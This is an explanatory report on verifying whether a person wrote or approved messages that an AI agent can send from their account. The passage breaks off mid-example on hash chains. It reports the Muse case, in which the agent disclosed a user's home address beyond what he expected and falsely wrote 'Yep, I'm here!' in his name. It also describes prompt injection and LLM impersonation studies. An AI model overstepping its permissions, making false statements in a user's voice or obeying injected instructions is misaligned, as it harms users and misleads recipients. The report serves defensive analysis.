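# Authenticating a person's own statements when an agent can speak from their account

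## Why an account no longer shows who is speaking

When a message arrives from someone's email or social media account, the recipient usually assumes that the account holder wrote it. There have always been exceptions, since thieves break into accounts and executives' staff have long answered mail in their employers' names, but the assumption has been reliable enough that people arrange sales, meetings and payments based on it. AI agents make it less reliable. An agent is software built on a language model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and people now let agents read their messages and reply from their accounts. A recipient who needs to know whether the account holder personally made a statement therefore needs evidence beyond the account it came from.

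In this report, the *principal* is the person whose account and identity the agent uses. The *recipient* is the person, service or other agent that has to decide whether a statement is the principal's own. A *marker* is anything that accompanies a statement to show that the principal made it, such as a phrase, a code, a signature or a confirmation by phone. A *label* is a notice that the agent wrote or sent the message.

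### The Muse case

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) wrote that a chatbot helps its user draft an email, while an agent like Muse can read a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply by itself.

Later that month Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him saying that he went into it "like a guinea pig". *Muse Said He Was Home* (2026), on Markus Brinsa's personal blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Robb was selling a used Logitech keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. He gave Muse his address for pickup, pickup times and payment options, and told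 it to keep conversations with buyers "short, casual, and human". Before taking over the listing, Muse asked him for permission with two buttons, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and he chose "Allow Always". He took this to mean that Muse could answer messages without asking him each time, but he expected it to check with him before accepting an offer.

Meta's agent Muse accepted 10 dollars from a Marketplace buyer named Usman and sent him the street address of its user, Robb. Usman arrived at about 9:15 p.m. with his wife and daughter, wrote that he was outside, and sent a photo of the door. At 9:27 Robb's account replied, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was not at home and didn't know anyone was coming. The family left at 9:38, and Usman gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology from Robb's account and offered to try another day. Several of these details come from Muse's own summary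 of the evening, in a screenshot that Robb posted and Constantin (2026) went through in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*.

Robb and Meta disagree about how far Muse went beyond its permissions. David Singleton, of the Muse team, said Meta's earlier investigations of similar reports had consistently found Muse following direct instructions and asking for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that Singleton's statement does not resolve Robb's case, and that the screenshots cannot resolve it either, since Muse may have done exactly what its settings allowed.

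According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, Muse told Robb that it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies, taken together, as permission to put the address into replies. It added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." This explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model composes it afterwards and it need not match whatever produced the behaviour. Still, it fits the lesson that the security firm Malwarebytes drew from the case in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (2026), that an agent may take permission to reply as permission to disclose private details or to commit its user to a meeting.

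The dispute over permissions matters less than one might expect to the question of who was speaking. Even if Meta is right and Robb had allowed all of it somewhere in the settings, he didn't write "Yep, I'm here!" or see it before it went out, and the message was false.

### What the buyer could and could not have known

Usman knew that the messages came from the account that had posted the listing, that they included an agreement to his price, and that the address they gave led to a real building. All of this was correct, and it is ordinarily plenty to know for a Marketplace sale.

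He had no way to learn whether Robb had read any of the conversation. The messages were in the first person and carried no notice that software might have written them. Robb's instruction to sound casual and human would have removed some stylistic hints that could have made a buyer wonder. The crucial message was even harder to doubt because it was about whether Robb was upstairs. People accept a person's own word on that sort of fact because the person is in the best position to know it, but Muse answered for Robb without being in that position.

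Usman could have asked "is this really you?", but the reply would have come through the same account, from whatever was already answering. For the same reason, the apology later that night was no better evidence of Robb's regret than "Yep, I'm here!" had been of his presence. Even the strongest clue, that nobody came down, suggested a rude seller at least as much as an absent one.

Meta operates both Muse and Marketplace, so its servers presumably held some record that software had composed the replies, but the buyer saw none of that information.

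### What a login proves

When somebody logs in to a service, the service checks one or more *authenticators*, such as a password, a code from a phone or a key stored on a device. If the check succeeds, the service opens a session and usually gives the browser or app a token, a string of characters sent with later requests so that the user does not have to log in again for each one. When a message is sent from the account, the service checks the token, but does not check again who is sending the message or whether the sender is a person.

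NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, describe the aim of authentication as establishing that "a given claimant is a subscriber who has been previously authenticated". A US government guide, *Mapping of SP 800-53 IA to SP 800-63*, describes it as confidence that the subject controls the technologies used for authentication and is the same subject who used the service before. Neither definition covers who wrote the messages sent from an account. People reasonably assumed it was the account holder, because until recently whoever controlled the session had usually also typed the words.

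An agent may get into the session by operating the principal's own browser, in which case the service receives the same tokens that the principal's clicks would have sent. Or the principal may grant the agent a token of its own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this a *delegated* identity, defined by what a person or organisation has authorised the software to do and carried by a verifiable grant that traces the permission back to whoever gave it. A separate token allows the service to tell the agent's actions from the principal's, but the person at the other end of the conversation may see the same name and photograph either way.

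Many organisations don't distinguish agents from people even internally. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and others let them inherit credentials that belonged to people. They add that verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. So even a recipient who learned that a message came from Robb's genuine, authorised Muse would not know whether Robb was at home.

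Some services respond by banning agents. Ma (2026) reports in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* that JPMorgan Chase will not let agents act in customer accounts, and that Amazon refuses to let Muse shop on its site. Where such a ban works, a login is nearly as good a sign as it used to be that the account's owner is acting. But someone who gets a message from a friend has no similar way to keep agents out of the friend's account.

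### An authorised agent and an outside impostor

An agent speaking from its user's account differs from the case recipients already know, in which a hacker posts from someone else's account. ProPublica's *Facebook Grew Marketplace to 1 Billion Users* describes how someone hacked the Facebook account of a Marketplace seller named Alfonsi and posted roughly 100 fraudulent listings for phones and vehicles. The listings directed buyers to the scammers' email address, and those who lost money got angry at Alfonsi. He warned Facebook repeatedly, but it banned him from Marketplace.

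To the buyers, the two cases look alike, since in both the statements came from the right account but its owner had never seen them. Most of the differences make an agent harder to deal with than an intruder. Alfonsi could truthfully say that an intruder had made the statements. Robb could only partly disclaim his, because he had given Muse access, approved automatic replies and supplied the address. The obvious remedy for an intrusion is also to remove the intruder and change the password, but an agent's owner usually wants it to keep working.

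The scammers had to steer buyers to an address of their own, and a cautious buyer might have balked at that. Muse, acting on the seller's behalf, stayed in the same thread and used the seller's real address. It also had better material than most thieves have. An agent with legitimate access to years of someone's mail can refer to last week's conversation and imitate how the person signs off.

An intruder generally wants to cheat the recipient, whereas an agent is generally trying to carry out a task for the principal. Most of the agent's messages will be harmless, and many will be what the principal wanted. Recipients therefore need to do more than spot fraud, because a message can be sent in good faith and still not be something the principal said.

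### Authorship, adoption and authorisation

"Did she really say this?" can be a question about three separate claims, and a marker that verifies one may not verify the others.

*Authorship* means the principal composed the words. *Adoption* means the principal saw these exact words and took responsibility for them, whoever composed them. *Authorisation* means the principal permitted the agent to send messages of this kind, but may not have seen this one.

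In an invented example, a homeowner named Ruth emails her builder: "Go ahead with the roof at £6,400. You can start on Monday." The builder receives the same two sentences in each of the following cases.

- Ruth types the email and sends it. She is the author, and she has adopted it.
- Her agent drafts it, and she reads the draft and presses send. She has adopted words that she did not compose.
- That morning she told the agent to settle the roof with the builder for anything under £7,000, and it wrote and sent the email while she was at work. She authorised it. She neither wrote nor saw it.
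- She wrote the email herself last week and left it in her drafts because she wanted to sleep on it. The agent, tidying up, found it and sent it. She is the author of every word and has adopted none of it.
- She asked the agent to collect quotes, and it accepted one. None of the three claims holds, although the agent may well have reasoned its way from her request to the acceptance, much as Muse reasoned from automatic replies to handing out an address.

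The claim the builder needs to verify depends on the situation. To order slates, he may only need to know that Ruth gave her agent authority to agree a price. If the email also said that scaffolding would block her front door for a fortnight, he would be wise to find out whether she had read that sentence, which is a matter of adoption. Authorship matters more in private life than in business. For example, a bereaved person who receives a letter of condolence assumes that the friend who sent it also wrote it, and is misled if the friend only glanced at an agent's draft and approved it.

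Adoption applies only to the exact words a person approved. If Ruth approves the email at £6,400 and the agent then changes the figure to £6,900 because the builder has pushed back, she has not adopted the new version, though she may have authorised it.

In the Muse case, Robb did not write "Yep, I'm here!" and had not adopted it. He and Meta disagree about whether he had authorised it. Their disagreement is hard to settle because authorisation depends on what a general permission covers, and each reader can interpret the scope of "Allow Always" differently.

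### The agent's reach

Everything that the agent can read, write or operate makes up its *reach*: accounts, files, keys, devices, channels. Every marker in the sections that follow faces the same test:

> A marker separates the principal from the agent only if it lies outside the agent's reach.

If the agent can produce a marker, the marker looks the same to the recipient whether it came from the principal or the agent, so it cannot show which of them is speaking. This is true of the account itself and of anything its contents reveal.

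An agent may know a marker, such as the family code word, but never write it because of good design or a plain instruction. The marker may then work quite well in practice, but the recipient is relying on the agent's conduct rather than on the marker, and the conduct is usually harder to check.

People often misjudge what their agents can access. Ma describes complaints that Meta's own employees posted internally about Muse. One had received a reminder on her phone to answer her sister's message on the messaging app Signal, although she did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. Muse probably read the message through Android's permission to read notifications. Signal encrypts messages between phones, but once a phone displays a message's text in a notification, any app with that permission can read it. A colleague reported that Muse had the permission by default. Meta's spokesperson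 said that users must opt in, and that employees have versions of Muse that differ from the public one. Whichever is right about the default, the employee was mistaken about what her agent could see, even though she worked for the company that made it. By that time people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times.

What an agent mentions is also a poor guide to what it can access. Another employee was chatting about tides and fishing weather when Muse recited balances for two of his financial accounts. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team attributed such messages to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented things as fact. An agent may therefore mention information it has never had access to, and may also leave out some of what it can access.

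An agent's reach also depends on what it had access to in the past. Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list." The comparison works well for things that an agent operates, which it can't use once its access is withdrawn, but not for information. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that a user can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" the data that the agent has already seen. If a code phrase sat in the principal's mailbox for one afternoon while the agent had access, it has to count as within reach from then on unless somebody can show that the agent neither read nor kept it, so it's safer to replace the phrase.

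A marker must pass this test, but one that passes may still fail for other reasons. For example, the principal may confirm a message without reading it, in which case the marker is genuine but the principal has only weakly adopted the message as their own.

### How an agent comes to produce a marker

If an agent can use a marker, it may attach it to a message because the principal told it to. Ruth might tell her agent to end every email with the phrase that she and her builder agreed on, to save herself the trouble. This is the most innocent way for an agent to end up using a marker, and probably the most awkward, because the person the marker is supposed to identify has given it away. Robb went partway towards this by instructing software to adopt the tone of a person in a conversation where the buyer would assume that person was Robb.

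An agent may also speak from the account on a stranger's instructions. It reads incoming mail and web pages as part of its work, and it can follow instructions that a stranger has placed in them, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, an invoice might include a line asking the agent to confirm payment and add the usual code. The stranger doesn't need to know the code because the agent already has it, and the agent can send the confirmation without the principal's knowledge.

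Or it may do so unprompted, without a request from the principal or an outsider. "Yep, I'm here!" is an example, by Robb's account. As far as the reports show, nobody told Muse to claim that he was at home; the reply was what a seller would plausibly write at that point in the conversation. An agent that has seen its principal close forty emails with a certain phrase may close the next one with it for the same kind of reason. On 20 September 2026, screenshots circulated of a user's claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a connected Gmail account without being asked. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that the message was ever sent, so the claim is evidence only of what people now find believable.

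A message that seems "unprompted" to the principal can still come from the developer's standing instructions. The same Meta team member traced the hallucinated messages to built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, so from the developer's point of view they were a feature that malfunctioned.

These routes need different remedies, but the recipient can't see which one a message took. The recipient is affected by their combined result, which is how often the agent's messages carry the marker.

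### How much a marker is worth

That effect can be put into numbers. Call a message *own* if the principal wrote or adopted it, and suppose for simplicity that the agent produced all the others. Let *p* be the share of messages that are the principal's own, *s* the rate at which the principal marks those messages, and *q* the rate at which the agent's messages carry the marker. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a marked message is the principal's own:

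P(own | marked) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)q)

The numerator is the share of all messages that are marked and are the person's own. The denominator is the share of all messages that are marked, whoever produced them.

Suppose 1,000 messages leave Ruth's account. She writes 300 of them (*p* = 0.3) and remembers the marker nine times out of ten (*s* = 0.9), so she marks 270. The agent writes the other 700. If it never produces the marker, every marked message is hers. If it produces the marker on 5% of its messages, that adds 35, and her share of the 305 marked messages is about 0.89. At 50%, the agent adds 350, and her share drops to about 0.44.

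A missing marker is evidence too, and the corresponding formula is

P(own | unmarked) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − q))

When *q* = 0, the unmarked messages are the 30 that Ruth forgot to mark and 700 from the agent, so the chance that an unmarked message is hers is 30 in 730, or about 0.04. The table gives both results for the same *p* and *s*.

| Rate at which the agent's messages carry the marker (*q*) | Chance that a marked message is the principal's own | Chance that an unmarked message is the principal's own |
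|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1 |

At *q* = 0.9 the agent marks its messages as often as Ruth marks hers, so the recipient's probability that a marked message is hers is 0.3, the same as with no marker at all. The marker multiplies the odds that the message is hers by the ratio of *s* to *q*, which is one when the two rates are equal. The last row is unusual but possible, since software can be set to mark every message, while people sometimes forget. A marked message is then slightly *less* likely than average to be Ruth's, and an unmarked message must be one she forgot to mark.

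The probability that Ruth wrote a marked message also depends on what share of all the messages she writes. With a leak of 5%, that probability is 0.89 when she writes 30% of them, but falls to about 0.49 when the agent takes over most of the correspondence and she writes only 5%. Markers get weaker as people delegate more, even if the markers and the agent's behaviour stay the same.

A missing marker is useful evidence only if the principal marks their own messages consistently. If Ruth marked just one in five of hers, an unmarked message would still have about a 0.26 chance of being hers, even with *q* = 0, when the builder could trust a marked message completely. That is close to the 0.3 chance before checking for a marker, so the builder would learn very little from its absence.

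These are averages, and they can badly mislead. An agent might produce the marker on only one message in a thousand, but that one might be a payment request that came from a stranger's hidden text. An attacker who can get the marker attached will do it on the messages where he gains from it. The builder therefore needs the *q* for messages like the one being checked, which nobody may ever have measured. The practical reason to keep a marker out of the agent's reach is that this holds *q* at or near zero for every kind of message, without anyone having to estimate it.

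### Some terms from cryptography

Several of the markers in later sections rest on a handful of cryptographic tools.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a public procedure computes from a message of any length. With a good procedure, changing even one character gives a different hash, and finding two messages with the same hash is infeasible. A hash can therefore stand in for the exact words that adoption requires. For example, the hash of Ruth's email with the figure £6,400 does not match the version with £6,900.

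A *shared-key authentication code* is a short string that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The recipient checks it by repeating the computation with the same key and comparing the results. Because both hold the key, either could have produced the code, so it doesn't prove to an outsider which of them did.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys instead. The signer computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign.

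*Replay* means reusing a marker that was valid for an earlier statement. Someone who finds a fixed code phrase in one email can paste it into a later one, and someone who has a signed "yes, go ahead" can attach it to a different proposal.

A *nonce* is a value used once, typically a random number that the recipient sends and the sender must include in what they sign or encode. Monday's answer won't pass on Thursday because it contains Monday's number.

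These methods were designed to keep out people who lack the key. A signature shows that someone or something signed the message with the private key. An agent with access to that key can sign a fresh nonce as easily as its principal can.

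## Writing style and personal knowledge

Someone who doubts a message usually starts by asking whether it sounds like the sender. Ruth's builder may know that she signs off with "cheers", never uses capital letters on her phone, and still teases him about the tarpaulin that blew into next door's pond. He can check a message against these details without arranging anything with her beforehand.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) studied how people tell a friend from an impostor by text in *Who are you?*. Thirty people played a game in groups of three who knew one another. One player chatted with the other two, who both claimed to be the same friend, and guessed which was genuine. Afterwards, the players said they had relied on writing habits such as word choice, on personality, and on facts about the friend's life.

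An agent with access to Ruth's mailbox has nearly all of this material. Her builder learned how she writes from the messages she sent him, and her sent folder holds copies. He has only a general impression of them, while the agent can reread every one and learn how her messages to him differ from those to her sister. The agent also has access to any personal knowledge that has passed through her accounts. Experiments are needed to show how well agents use this material.

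### Whether recipients look at all

Style can help only if the recipient is at least a little suspicious, and in everyday correspondence people mostly aren't. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 American adults a ChatGPT-generated email from a fictional person called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback. Zhu and Molnar told some participants that Alex had written every word, some that a chatbot had, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about who wrote it, as with ordinary email. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and trustworthiness, and Zhu and Molnar standardised and averaged the ratings. In the table, *d* is the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

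| What participants heard about the email | Average impression of Alex | Gap from the "Alex wrote it" group (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 | – |
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| It could be either | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| A chatbot generated it | −0.94 | 1.69 |

People who were told nothing about who wrote the email judged Alex about as favourably as people who believed Alex had written it, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Mentioning the possibility of AI made participants only slightly harsher. If their rating is a weighted average of the ratings for a human and a chatbot, the weight on the chatbot is (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or about one in five. (They may have suspected a chatbot more than that but been reluctant to hold it against Alex.) Yet 46% of the same participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message within the past two weeks. On average,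 they guessed that only 34% of the people close to them had ever done so.

Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment seven months later, with 654 new participants and more casual material, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the results were the same. Participants who were told nothing about who had written the message assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. Molnar wrote in The Conversation that, across both experiments and more than 1,300 participants, frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else when they were told nothing. When frequent users learned that a message was AI-generated, they held it against the sender slightly less than people who rarely or never used AI. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins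 (2026) also found a penalty for AI-written messages, which gives senders a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

The experiments show that people rarely start to wonder who wrote a message. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and even participants who had to imagine Alex as a close friend had no memory of how Alex normally writes, so the results don't show that Ruth's sister would miss a change in how Ruth writes.

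### Spotting AI text by eye

People are bad at spotting AI text even when they are looking for it. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) describes an early test in which Jeff Hancock and his collaborators showed people profiles of the kind found on OkCupid, Airbnb and the freelancing site Guru. Participants told human from AI text with 50–52% accuracy, about the same as chance. They tended to agree with one another, so they weren't guessing at random. They wrongly took the first person, mentions of family, an informal tone and good grammar as signs of a human writer. Language models learn from text full of these features and can reproduce them on request.

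Later models are even better at passing for people. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a test by Jones and Bergen in which GPT-4.5, instructed to play a persona, passed as human in 73% of games. Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages* describes a pilot study at Brigham Young University in which 25 volunteers guessed which of twelve personalised texts came from GPT-4. They were right about half the time. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with the earlier work.

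So far this has been about whether a human wrote something, but the builder wants to know whether Ruth in particular wrote it. He has years of her messages to compare it with.

### Imitations judged by people who know the original

Acquaintances have an advantage over strangers in recognizing a person's own replies. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), judges picked the most plausible reply from a set containing one volunteer's real reply and several generated ones. Five strangers chose some of the generated replies at least as often as the real one, while seven acquaintances chose the real one most often.

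In a much larger test, *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people and had 114 of those people's acquaintances chat for three minutes with either the real person or an imitation. The acquaintances correctly identified the real person 71% of the time. Given a sample chat and a store of the person's memories, GPT-4o passed as the real person in only 5% of conversations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. The prompted models were mostly too polished and too enthusiastic. The best imitation came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the researchers trained further on the person's own messages for less than five dollars. It passed in 44% of conversations and fooled some family members.

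The acquaintances also mistook the real person for a machine in nearly three in ten conversations. A recipient who relies on style will sometimes accuse the principal of being an agent.

Wellyanto and colleagues tested a newer system based on ten years of one author's messages, using 20 of the author's friends and colleagues as judges. When choosing between the system and a human friend imitating the author, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When choosing between the system and the author, they correctly chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance. With so few rounds, the judges' true rate of correctly choosing the author over the system could be from about 43% to 82%, so the experiment can't show that friends are unable to tell the difference.

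The evidence on close acquaintances is therefore limited. These three experiments involved imitations of 14 people in all, in staged conversations, and the judges had to pick out the real person, which people don't do when they read a routine email. None of the experiments tested the most relevant case, in which an agent carries on a real correspondence from the principal's own mailbox and the recipient has no reason to be suspicious. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that recipients would be worse at detecting imitation in that case than in the laboratory.

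### Automated authorship tests

Software might detect imitations that friends miss. Forensic linguists use *authorship verification*, which compares a disputed text with texts known to be a particular person's and scores how likely it is that the same person wrote both. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o rewrite other people's emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular individuals, then ran six verification methods on the results. The methods rejected most of the imitations, however elaborate the prompt. One likely reason is that GPT-4o repeated words less than people do.

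In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) got a seemingly opposite result for emails. They gave six models five writing samples from each of 400 everyday authors. Their verification software attributed about 96% of the imitated emails to the author being imitated, but only 17–21% of the imitated blog posts. Both teams took their emails from the archive of the bankrupt company Enron. The difference probably lies in the subject matter. Wang and colleagues' models worked from a summary of an email the author had written, and even without writing samples, about 85% of the resulting emails passed verification. Most of the apparent success therefore came from writing about the right things. This doesn't help the builder much, since Ruth's agent will also be writing about the right subject, her roof.

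*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), the most recent of these tests, had six models available in January 2026 imitate 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. Gemini 3 Pro passed the same-author test 32.5% of the time, and the other five between 0 and 2.5%. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. It reproduced roughly 700 sentences word for word under each of two prompts, even when told not to, whereas the reviewers repeated only 58 of their own sentences from one set of reviews to another. A forensic analyst would find such copying suspicious, but a friend would think a copied sentence sounded like the person who first wrote it.

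These attacks were simple, using a prompt and a few samples. Gupta and Ishihara cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose more strategic attacks with open models achieved impersonation rates of up to 78%.

A recipient can seldom use such software anyway, because a message like "Yep, I'm here!" has only three words, while the reviews had about 700 each. General AI detectors are also unreliable on single messages. The Reuters Institute reports that Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, an outlet that covers digital deception, created 588 AI samples to exploit weaknesses he had found in the detector Pangram. It labelled 86% of them human. Mantzarlis considers Pangram a solid tool for estimating how much of a large collection is AI-written, but he worries about its use on individual texts.

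Even a perfect authorship test would show only who wrote an email. If Ruth reads her agent's draft, agrees with every word and presses send, the test should reject the email even though she has adopted it as her own. If the agent sends an old draft that Ruth wrote but hadn't yet decided to send, the email will pass.

### Quirks adopted on purpose

Some writers now try to make their style more distinctive. In Tom's Guide's *Tired of being flagged by AI?*, Amanda Caswell advises writers whose work has been wrongly flagged to pick three to five "human markers", such as a bit of slang, a recurring sentence structure or a formatting habit, and use them consistently. She also suggests keeping outlines and version histories, which are better evidence because they record the work as it was done.

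Style markers have a basic flaw when an agent has access to the writer's own mailbox. A quirk identifies Ruth only to people who have already seen it in her messages, where the agent can find it too. The agent couldn't copy a new quirk at first, but the builder wouldn't recognise it.

Deliberate quirks are also the easiest part of a style to copy. In one of Zeng and Nini's conditions, GPT-4o first analysed the samples and listed features to imitate, such as punctuation habits and favourite words. A habit that someone chose because it is noticeable would likely be on such a list. The imitations could still be detected from subtler features, including how often words recurred, but few readers could spot these by eye.

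Zeng and Nini describe a murder case in which a human impostor had the same trouble. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie in 2012 and sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists later found that she had used them for a different grammatical purpose than he did.

Typos are also unreliable evidence that a person wrote a message. *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Nicole Ellison of the University of Michigan, whose earlier research found that people read typos in dating profiles as a sign of carelessness or poor education. She says a typo may now suggest that the writer cared enough to write personally. But typos can signal this only while they are accidental. According to the Reuters Institute, some writers already add them to emails and cover letters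 on purpose, and an agent needs only one line of instruction to do the same.

### What style is still good for

Style can still help recipients. A stranger who has broken into an account and hasn't studied the old messages may get the tone badly wrong, and so may an agent that nobody has asked to imitate anyone. Shi and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much style helps. Suppose, as before, that 30% of the messages from Ruth's account are her own, and that a friend recognises her as often as the study's participants recognised the real person. If the agent imitates her no better than the prompted GPT-4o did, a message that the friend judges genuine has about a 0.85 chance of being hers. If it does as well as the model trained on personal messages, the chance is about 0.40, not much higher than the 0.30 the friend started with.

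The friend can't tell which kind of agent is writing, so a message that doesn't sound like Ruth is a good reason to check with her some other way. Even a message that does sound like her is only weak evidence that she wrote it, especially when the agent has years of her mail to learn from.

### Private jokes and shared memories

Personal knowledge can be much stronger evidence than style. Wellyanto and colleagues gave their players set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would have made the game trivial. But an agent that can search the person's mailbox might find the answer in a thank-you note. Shi and colleagues gave their best model a searchable memory built from the person's old messages, and its average rating for seeming human rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 7 on topics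 that called for personal knowledge. The margins of error make this gain uncertain, but the real people scored only 5.1.

The builder would do better to ask about something that neither of them ever wrote down, such as what Ruth shouted when he put his foot through her ceiling. This passes the test of reach as long as no text to her sister, photo caption or call transcript records it. It also depends on Ruth remembering, a weakness that a secret agreed in advance avoids. The builder needs an actual answer, because either Ruth or an agent that doesn't know could write "Ha, don't remind me!" If she answers in the same thread, her reply goes into the mailbox, and he will need a different memory next time.

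## Shared secrets and one-time codes

Ruth and her builder can agree on a secret in advance, while they are both in her kitchen, so that they don't have to rely on what she happens to remember. The secret might be a word that she puts in her emails, or a key that a device uses to compute a new code each time. Either method protects them less if an agent can learn more about the secret by reading the messages.

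Passwords for remote computers raised the same problem. *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (Lamport, 1981) lists three ways an intruder can learn a password: reading the system's files, intercepting the user's messages, or benefiting from the user's carelessness. Lamport showed how to prevent the first two, but wrote that no password protocol can prevent the third because a system cannot distinguish two people who present the same password. An agent may have all three opportunities, since it can search files, it sees outgoing messages, and its principal may tell it the secret.

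### A fixed code word

Criminals can now use AI to imitate a relative's voice, and the National Cybersecurity Alliance estimates that a convincing clone takes only about 30 seconds of audio and video. To guard against this, the FBI (2024) advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase, and a later FBI warning repeats the advice. The Alliance suggests asking for the word whenever an urgent call or message arrives.

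A code word is good protection against a stranger who has recordings of someone's voice but has never seen the family's messages. An agent with access to the principal's mailbox can read those messages. Suppose Ruth and her builder agree on "heron". The first time she puts it in an email, he has good evidence that the email is hers. But the word is then in her sent folder, and her agent can add it to any email it writes. Similarly, NIST does not count passwords as resistant to replay, because the user sends the same thing every time.

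The builder can also reveal the word by accident, for instance by replying "You forgot to say heron." Saying the word only on the phone keeps it out of the mailbox, unless software transcribes the call.

A word that a whole family shares is even more exposed. If five relatives each have an agent, and each agent independently has a 10% chance of having encountered the word, the chance that at least one has encountered it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the word leaks, the family can't agree on a new one by email.

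### Time-based codes

An authenticator app shows a short code, usually six digits, that changes every 30 seconds. People mostly use these codes to log in to websites, but two people can also use them with each other by putting the same secret key into both phones. Ruth adds the current code to her email, and the builder compares it with the code his phone computes.

M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, specify how to compute it:

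code = Truncate(HMAC(K, T)), where T = ⌊(t − T₀) / X⌋

K is the secret key and t is the current time, in seconds since the start of 1970. T₀ is the starting point, normally zero, and X is the length of a time step, normally 30 seconds. The half-brackets mean rounding down, so T is the number of whole steps that have passed. With the normal values, T is 1 at 59 seconds and 2 at 60 seconds. HMAC combines a key with data, and Truncate shortens the result to something a person can type.

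An agent that has read a hundred old codes still can't work out the key or the next code. Replaying an old code also fails if the builder refuses old codes and, as NIST requires of services, accepts each code only once. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing no more than one extra time step for delays, which suits a website that checks the code at once but is awkward for email. A builder who reads an email hours later would have to work out what the code was when the message arrived.

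A more serious weakness is that the code depends only on the key and the time, not on the message. Emails agreeing to £6,400 and £6,900 carry the same code if Ruth's account sends them within the same half-minute. An agent that can edit her outgoing mail can change the figure and leave the code alone. It can also take the code from her draft, put it on a different email and send that one first. NIST says that codes people type in are not resistant to phishing for a similar reason. Nothing ties the code to the session the person intended, so an impostor who receives it can pass it straight on to the real service.

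Where the key is stored also matters. If it is in an app on a phone that the agent operates, the agent can read the codes off the screen. Some password managers fill in codes from within the browser, where a browser agent may be able to use them. NIST also allows users to export the key to a sync service. The QR code that sets up an authenticator app contains the key, so a forgotten screenshot of it is enough to generate every future code. NIST treats typing in a code as a sign that a person meant to authenticate, but that inference fails when software can both read the code and type it.

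A separate, unconnected token with its own screen is safer. It should hold a key that Ruth uses only with her builder. The FBI tells people never to give anyone a two-factor code by email or message, and that is still good advice for any code that gives access to an account.

### One-time lists and hash chains

A cheaper solution is a printed list of random codes. The builder keeps one copy and gives another to Ruth, who uses the codes in order and crosses them off. The agent sees each code as she sends it, but the builder won't accept that code again, and the agent can't use it to predict the next one. Many websites issue recovery codes that work this way. Users of a login program by Markus Kuhn of the University of Cambridge also carry a paper list, while the computer stores only hashes of the codes.

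A paper list of codes is out of the agent's reach until somebody photographs it with a phone that uploads pictures to the cloud. The agent may also have the whole list if Ruth generated it on her own laptop and left the file there.

With an ordinary list, Ruth and the builder must each keep every code or a hash of it. Lamport found a way for the recipient to store just one value at a time. It relies on a *one-way function* F, which is easy to compute, but given y, it is infeasible to find an x for which F(x) = y. The user picks a secret x, applies F repeatedly to produce a *hash chain*, and then uses the values in reverse order.

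For a small example, let F square a number and take the remainder after dividing by 7387. Ruth picks 1234 as her secret. Its square is 1,522,756, which leaves a remainder of 1034. Applying F again gives 5428, then 3828, then 5163:

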